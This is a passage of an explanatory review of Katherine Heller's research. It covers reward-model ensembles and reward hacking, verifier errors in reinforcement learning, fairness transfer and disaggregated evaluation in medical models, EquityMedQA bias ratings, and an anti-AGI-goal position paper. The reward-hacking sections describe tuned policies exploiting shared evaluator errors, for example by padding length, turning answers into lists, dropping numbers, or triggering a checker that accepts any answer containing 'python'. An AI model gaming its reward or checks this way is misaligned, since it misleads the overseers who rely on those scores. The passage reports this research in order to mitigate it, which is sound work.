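| Off-topic | 2.0, −1.0, −0.8, −1.2, −0.9 | −0.38 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.58 |
| Padded | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 |

The first model alone would rank the off-topic answer above the good one. The mean and the other rules all rank the good answer higher. If the first model had given the off-topic answer 7 instead of 2, that answer's mean would have been 0.62, and only the cautious rules would have ranked it below the good one. But all five models overrate the padded answer equally, so it wins under every rule.

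### What the ensembles improved

The researchers judged the results with a still larger T5 reward model, which they trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often this larger model scored the chosen answer above one from the untuned policy. The reward models in the table are the 3-billion-parameter ones, and each ensemble averages the scores of five of them.

| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant answers, best of 32 |
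|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Ensemble, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The combining rules performed similarly, and the mean was usually the best or close to it, which suggests that outlier scores from single models were not the main problem. The gains from ensembling were also modest compared with those from using a larger model. On summaries, one 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models (85.3% against 85.0%), although the five have more parameters in total. On assistant answers, the five smaller models did slightly better.

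Ensembles mattered more under reinforcement learning, where the policy moves further from its starting point. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the evaluator's average score for all three kinds of reward model. The score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and only from 1.75 to 1.22 for ensembles with different pretraining seeds.

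A second evaluator, the language model PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles above single models, but it found more reward hacking than the first. Unlike PaLM 2, the first evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the tuned policies' outputs. On the assistant task, about half the answers had become lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, where people preferred lists no more often than they rejected them. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries tuned for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, since making fewer claims leaves less room for error. These changes appeared with the ensemble of separately pretrained models as well as with its individual members.

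The summaries grew longer because people in the preference data had slightly preferred longer ones. All the reward models learned this preference, and tuning made the summaries far longer than the ones people had seen. The lists are harder to explain, because people in the preference data didn't favor them.

Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases and to agree, often wrongly, about cases far from their training data. Suppose five reward models are trained on summaries that differ in length by no more than twenty words, and each learns to add between 0.09 and 0.11 points for every ten extra words. Given a summary with a hundred extra words, they all apply the same pattern and add between 0.9 and 1.1 points. Readers may lose patience long before that, but the training data contains no comparisons that could teach the models this. The models agree because they were trained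 similarly, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Why did another group find more?

Two months earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their ensembles also had five members, which differed only in fine-tuning seed. With best-of-$n$ sampling, they saw no reward hacking, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, when they scored each answer by the lowest reward any member gave it or by the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. With reinforcement learning, these rules prevented reward hacking only when combined with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

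The difference is more likely to come from how the answers were judged than from ensemble diversity, since Eisenstein's ensembles were the more diverse. Coste and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled the training pairs and also scored the final answers. If the gold model itself overrated lists or long answers, a policy that produced them would have counted as a success. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. Random flips favour no particular feature, but real people may consistently prefer longer answers, and every member of an ensemble can learn that preference.

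Eisenstein's team also trained policies roughly to convergence at each value of $\lambda$, while Coste's team tracked the score during a single run, when the policy may not yet have found every weakness. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time. The results conflict less than the conclusions, since both groups found that ensembles help and that reinforcement learning can still exploit them if the KL penalty is too weak.

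### Better ensembles, merged models and distance

Later theory explains why adding members brings so little. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the variance of the mean error of $J$ judges, each with error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\big[1 + (J-1)\rho\big]}{J}$$

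In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. They also prove that the judges' scores cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. In the invented example, the five scores would be the same whether the padded answer deserves 1.5, or deserves 0.6 and the scores share an error of 0.9.

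On school mathematics problems, their ensemble of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges, and no other way of combining the judges' scores clearly beat taking the mean. The model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain may be a different size with stronger models.

More sophisticated rules for combining scores have the same limit. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the usual rules are special cases or approximations of one formula, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average is over the plausible scores. The result approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the minimum when it is small. For the off-topic answer, $\beta = 1$ gives −0.78, between the mean and the minimum. For the padded answer, the formula gives 1.5 for every $\beta$.

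Running five reward models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers merge several into one by averaging their weights. *Merge and Guide* (2025) found that a merged model closely approximates the average of the separate models' predictions. If so, it should also make the errors they share. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained one reward model with several internal "experts" and then merged the experts. Policies tuned on it generally scored higher than those tuned on a four-member ensemble, but their scores still peaked and then declined. The evaluator in this experiment was trained on the same preference data as the merged model, so it may have missed some of the hacking.

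Using a larger reward model doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with up to 20 billion parameters on pairs of good and hacked answers. On average, they scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that explicitly represent distance from the training data. A Gaussian process, like the one in the original Duke sepsis model, does this. One method they cite uses Gaussian processes to learn preferences, and comes from a 2005 paper co-written by Ghahramani, Heller's doctoral supervisor.

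The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes a version for large neural networks called SNGP. It constrains the network to keep unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones in its internal representation, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. SNGP detects unfamiliar inputs about as well as an ensemble, with little more computation than a single model needs. But it does not capture uncertainty about which of several quite different solutions training might have reached, which is the uncertainty that causes underspecification. The two methods therefore miss different things, and it could make sense to combine them.

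Distance from the preference data is a crude guide, though, because an answer can be unlike anything in that data and still be excellent. A penalty on unfamiliar answers will therefore suppress some improvements. Distance and ensemble disagreement can also conflict. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies that earlier training had kept closer to their starting model wrote answers nearer to the reward model's training data, yet an ensemble disagreed more about those answers. *RewardUQ* found that no uncertainty method was best throughout, and that the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. It measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates without tuning a policy on them, so it doesn't show which method would best resist reward hacking.

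### Does the lesson apply to automatic checkers?

Much recent training of reasoning models takes its reward from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs code against a set of tests. These checkers make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% without the reversals. In another, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can learn to trigger a consistent error like this one, whereas random errors give it no pattern to learn.

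Shared errors are common among these checkers as well. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models, used as judges, count as about two independent votes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a language model marking the answers against written criteria. A weak marker made about seven times as many exploitable mistakes as a strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same. The criteria were also incomplete. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers without them. Markers in an ensemble that used the same criteria would share those omissions.

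Ensembles of checkers would probably reduce reward hacking without ending it, as ensembles of reward models do. This is an inference, because the methods for combining judges in Gupta and Joshi's review had not been tried inside reinforcement learning. Exact checks of mathematical answers are probably the safest, because they usually err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Code tests more often accept wrong answers, an error that a policy can exploit.

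Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that you cannot tell from a checker's own training record whether it is accepting wrong answers, because the record would be identical if all the accepted answers were correct. Collecting more of it therefore doesn't help. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers against an independent source of truth and using the results to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, this reduced the number of wrong answers the checker accepted and increased the number of correct ones.

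## What does she think responsible AI requires, and how has she tested it in medicine?

In *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023), a blog post for her Google team, Context in AI Research, Heller treats responsibility as work on every stage of building an AI system: collecting data, designing the model, deploying it and gathering feedback from people.

The team had projects at each stage. For data, it developed Healthsheets, which document a health dataset's origins and limits. Heller's reason was that privacy laws such as the American HIPAA and the European GDPR do not ensure that people collect, document and use data ethically. This is the closest she comes in the post to a view on regulation. For models, she pointed to the work on underspecification and to causal methods for predicting where a model will become unfair. The deployment projects included a phone app for people with multiple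 sclerosis, and the feedback came partly from African research communities. The post shows her priorities, but she doesn't set out what a model must achieve before release or when a team should give up on one.

Heller sounded more confident about algorithms in an undated interview with Tara Chklovski from her years at Duke. She hoped predictive algorithms would become common in medicine because "they do a lot better than human judgement". She had turned to medical research after her mother died of a brain injury. Heller had lived in a hospital for six months and seen how badly it used data. She was answering different questions in the interview and the post, so they don't show that she changed her mind. But her confidence went beyond the evidence from her own sepsis project, since the main published tests compared Sepsis Watch with other scoring methods, not with doctors' judgement.

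### Does a fair model stay fair in another hospital?

Heller writes in her post that causal knowledge helps engineers anticipate whether a model's fairness will hold under a distribution shift. Much of the evidence comes from *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022). Heller is one of the paper's 17 authors.

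Their method starts with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the graph for skin disease, age and sex influence which condition a patient has, and all three influence the photograph. The researchers then add the site where the data come from and test which parts of the graph it affects directly. For each variable $U$, the hypothesis that the site has no direct effect is

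$$P(U \mid \mathrm{pa}(U), S=0) = P(U \mid \mathrm{pa}(U), S=1)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(U)$ stands for the direct causes of $U$, and $S$ is 0 at the original site and 1 at the new one.

In an invented example, a condition affects 10% of patients under 50 and 30% of older patients at both sites. If 20% of patients are older at the original site and 50% at the new one, the overall rates are 14% and 20%. The test gives more weight to patients whose age group is scarce at their site, so that both sites have the same age mix and both rates become 20%. The graph needs an arrow from site to age but none from site to the condition.

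The arrows matter because some kinds of fairness hold under some shifts but not others. If the sites differ only in their mix of ages and sexes, a model's error rates for patients of a given group and condition should stay the same. This is no longer guaranteed if the new site also uses different cameras.

Schrouff and colleagues trained ten copies of a skin model on 12,024 American cases and tested them on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 1 percentage point on American patients and almost 13 on Colombian ones. They also found that the site had direct effects on every variable in the graph. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and the images differed after adjustment for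 age, sex and condition.

The other case used records from a Boston hospital. The researchers trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then applied it to 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. Age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the units, probably because of the reason for admission, which was not among the model's inputs.

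A common remedy is to adjust the model's predictions until its error rates are equal across groups. In the general units, this cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8, but in the cardiac units it widened the gap to 11.4 points. The adjustment had probably favoured the groups that needed help in the general units, and some of those groups did not need it in the cardiac units.

Another remedy is to use only inputs whose relationships stay the same despite the shift. In the intensive care example, so much had changed that no observed input qualified, so the model would have given every patient the same prediction. Other methods retrain the model for each new site, but many need labelled data from that site.

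Because of these results, the researchers recommended collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, running the model there at first without letting it affect treatment, and monitoring its fairness after release. Their tests are better at finding shifts than at ruling them out, because a small sample can hide a real difference. The graphs are also assumptions, and a missing variable, such as the reason for admission, can make them misleading.

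### When equal scores mislead

All of this assumes that a gap between groups is a sign of unfairness. The usual check is disaggregated evaluation, reporting a model's performance separately for each group. Valan and colleagues used it to find that Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and White patients in Ohio. But *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a perfect model will usually perform differently across groups whose underlying risks differ. Heller is one of the paper's 15 authors.

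Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients with a normal blood test and 60% of those with an abnormal one, whichever group they belong to. The model estimates these risks exactly and raises an alarm when a patient's risk is above 50%. Each group has 100 patients, but abnormal tests are more common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal test | 80 | 40 |
| Abnormal test (alarm) | 20 | 60 |
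| Ill patients | 20 | 40 |
| Ill patients detected (recall) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Alarms that are right (precision) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Healthy patients who trigger an alarm | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |

The model seems to overlook ill patients in group A and to be less accurate for group B, although it gives the same prediction for any two patients with the same test result. Forcing the scores to match would do harm. The hospital could lower recall in group B to 60% only by ignoring a third of that group's alarms, which would miss 12 more ill patients without helping group A. It could raise recall in group A to 90% only by sending alarms for 60 patients with normal tests, 54 of them healthy.

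Pfohl and colleagues therefore propose comparing each group with the whole population after giving the population that group's mix of some variable, such as test results:

$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[\,m \mid A = a\,] - M_a$$

Here $m$ is the performance measure, the first term is its average in group $a$, and $M_a$ is its average in the reweighted population. In the example, the model is right for 90% of patients with normal tests and 60% of those with abnormal ones. With group B's mix of tests, the reweighted population's accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%, the same as group B's. $T_B$ is therefore zero, so the difference in test results accounts for the whole gap.

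This comparison can also mislead. A model that never raised an alarm would be useless to both groups, but $T_a$ would again be zero for each, because its accuracy also depends only on the test result. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method cannot always distinguish gaps that a good model would have from gaps that a bad model causes. They recommend using it alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluation.

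They also tried the method on American census data. When the task was to predict whether someone earned over $50,000, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups. Those differences generally did not explain the gaps in predicting who had public health insurance. For that task, adding a person's group as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

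Incomplete records make the problem worse. Suppose half of the ill patients with abnormal tests in group B never reach the hospital, so its records show 18 ill patients out of 42 instead of 36 out of 60. A model that takes group into account would learn a risk of 43% for such patients instead of 60%. It would still look well calibrated on the hospital's records, and no one could find the error from those records alone without knowing, or assuming, how patients had gone missing.

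### Asking people to find bias

Labels can be biased as well. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) cites a widely used American algorithm that used patients' health costs to measure their medical needs and so rated Black patients healthier than equally sick White patients. A language model's free-text answers often have no label at all, so the paper uses human judges instead. Heller is one of 30 authors, and the paper credits her with drafting and revising, not with designing the study or analysing the data.

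The team built EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions meant to provoke biased medical answers.

| Dataset | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Health queries, many with a biased premise |
| EHAI | 300 | Well-meant questions about health in the United States |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Questions written by people to target known failures of Med-PaLM 2 |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Variations written by Med-PaLM 2 on questions that had drawn biased answers |
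| TRINDS | 106 | Questions about tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Questions that differ in a detail such as race or location |
| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs written by Med-PaLM 2 |

Med-PaLM 2, a Google language model tuned for medicine, answered a sample of 661 questions from the FBRT-LLM set and all the questions from the other sets. The judges, who were 11 physicians, 9 health equity experts and 262 American consumers, gave 17,099 ratings. In an *independent* rating, a judge looked for bias in one answer, such as stereotyped language or failure to challenge a prejudiced question. In a *pairwise* rating, the judge chose the less biased of two answers to the same question. In a *counterfactual* rating, the judge considered the answers to two questions that differed in one detail. The judge first decided whether the ideal answers should differ, since a patient's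 location can properly change the likely diagnosis but race usually should not.

Equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA, against 3.0% for ordinary health questions, so the EquityMedQA questions drew out more bias, as intended. Physicians reported a similar rate on EquityMedQA, 14.1%. When the two groups compared Med-PaLM 2's answers with those of an older model, Med-PaLM, they rated most pairs as ties, but both groups chose Med-PaLM 2 as less biased more often than they chose Med-PaLM.

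The groups disagreed much more on a mix of ordinary and provocative questions, the only set that consumers rated. The last column shows how well judges within a group agreed on whether an answer was biased, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judges | Ratings that reported bias | Answers a majority called biased | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 7.8% | 1.7% | 0.09 |
| Equity experts | 21.7% | 8.0% | 0.12 |
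| Consumers | 42.9% | 21.0% | 0.02 |

Consumers aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for those aged 65 and over. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may look for biological explanations, equity experts for social ones, and consumers for what matches their own experience. Consumers may also have chosen "biased" out of caution when they lacked the expertise to judge.

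The low agreement is a serious weakness. A second measure of agreement was much higher (0.74, 0.40 and 0.52), but it is calculated as if chance would split the ratings evenly between "biased" and "unbiased", which inflates agreement when judges nearly always say "unbiased". The researchers reasonably point out that people with different backgrounds should be expected to disagree about bias. But the judges also disagreed with others in their own group, so a single rating is weak evidence about an answer, and most of the EquityMedQA answers received only one rating from each expert group.

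The experts also missed plain errors. The team tested nine questions known to draw out false beliefs about race, and five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the misconception that Black and White patients' skin differs in thickness, but only one judge in each group reported bias. Most judges also accepted answers that recommended outdated, race-adjusted formulas for kidney function. The true rate of bias may therefore be higher than the experts reported. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they tested only two models and that their method cannot show whether a deployed system would harm patients.

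Later researchers have treated the toolbox mainly as a precedent. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) and *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) both cite it as an approach to exposing harm. The latter changes details about child patients and checks whether models then rate them as more or less urgent. *FairMedQA* (2025) criticizes EquityMedQA as expensive and hard to scale because it relies on human experts, and offers questions with fixed correct answers that a program can mark. This criticism is reasonable given how little the judges agreed, but a fixed answer key cannot detect when a correct answer uses insulting language or blames patients for poor access to care.

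Nearly all the judges came from the United States, Britain and India. Heller has also co-written studies in African countries. One, summarized by Google Research, included interviews with 50 experts in 17 countries and a survey of 672 members of the public in five. The public mostly trusted AI in healthcare, with moderate concern, while mistrust and ethical problems were major themes among the experts. She also helped create AfriMed-QA, a set of medical questions from over 60 medical schools in 15 African countries.

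### Against a single goal for the field

Heller and 15 co-authors wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025), a position paper about who should choose the goals of AI research. They object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) the field's main aim. The term usually means AI that matches people across a very wide range of mental tasks, but its definition is disputed, and Heller and her co-authors deliberately offer none.

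They describe six "traps" that they believe the goal makes worse. People can use the same word without noticing that they disagree about what it means (the "illusion of consensus"), and vague concepts make claims hard to test ("supercharging bad science"). Researchers can present a choice about which abilities society should value as purely technical ("presuming value-neutrality"), or adopt a goal because of money or luck ("goal lottery"). They can also rely on a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for ("generality debt"), and leave other disciplines and affected communities out of the decision ("normalized exclusion").

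The paper uses "underspecification" for goals and concepts that are too vague to test. In the 2020 paper that Heller co-led, the term describes a training procedure that can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. This can happen even when the goal is as specific as "predict which patients will develop kidney injury within 48 hours."

Heller and her coauthors recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They argue that a better definition of AGI would not make it a good goal, because a single unifying goal conflicts with pluralism, the term now carries too much hype for any definition to remove, and technology should aim to benefit people. They credit Morris and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed levels of AGI similar to those for self-driving cars, with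 avoiding some of the traps, and concede that other attempts might succeed too.

The argument about hype is stronger than the one about pluralism, which will persuade only readers who already accept the paper's recommendations. The paper gives many examples of poor research practice, but most of these problems exist throughout AI research, and it does not measure whether pursuing AGI makes them worse. Its fallback goal of "supporting and benefiting human beings" is at least as vague as AGI, although it cites established ways of testing whether a product meets people's needs.

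There is also a good case for AGI as a research goal. Work on general systems has produced useful specialized ones, including Med-PaLM 2, which Google built by tuning a general language model. A distant goal can guide a field before anyone can define it exactly, and some supporters of AGI have proposed tests for it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested asking whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. He and his co-founder Shane Legg expect AGI within years. If they are right, governments and companies need to plan for such systems whether or not AGI is a good research goal.

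As a co-author of the paper, Heller disagrees with her company's AI leaders about what the field should aim for. It is unclear from this whether she also thinks their forecasts are wrong, or what she thinks about catastrophic risk from AI, which neither her blog post nor the Duke interview discusses.
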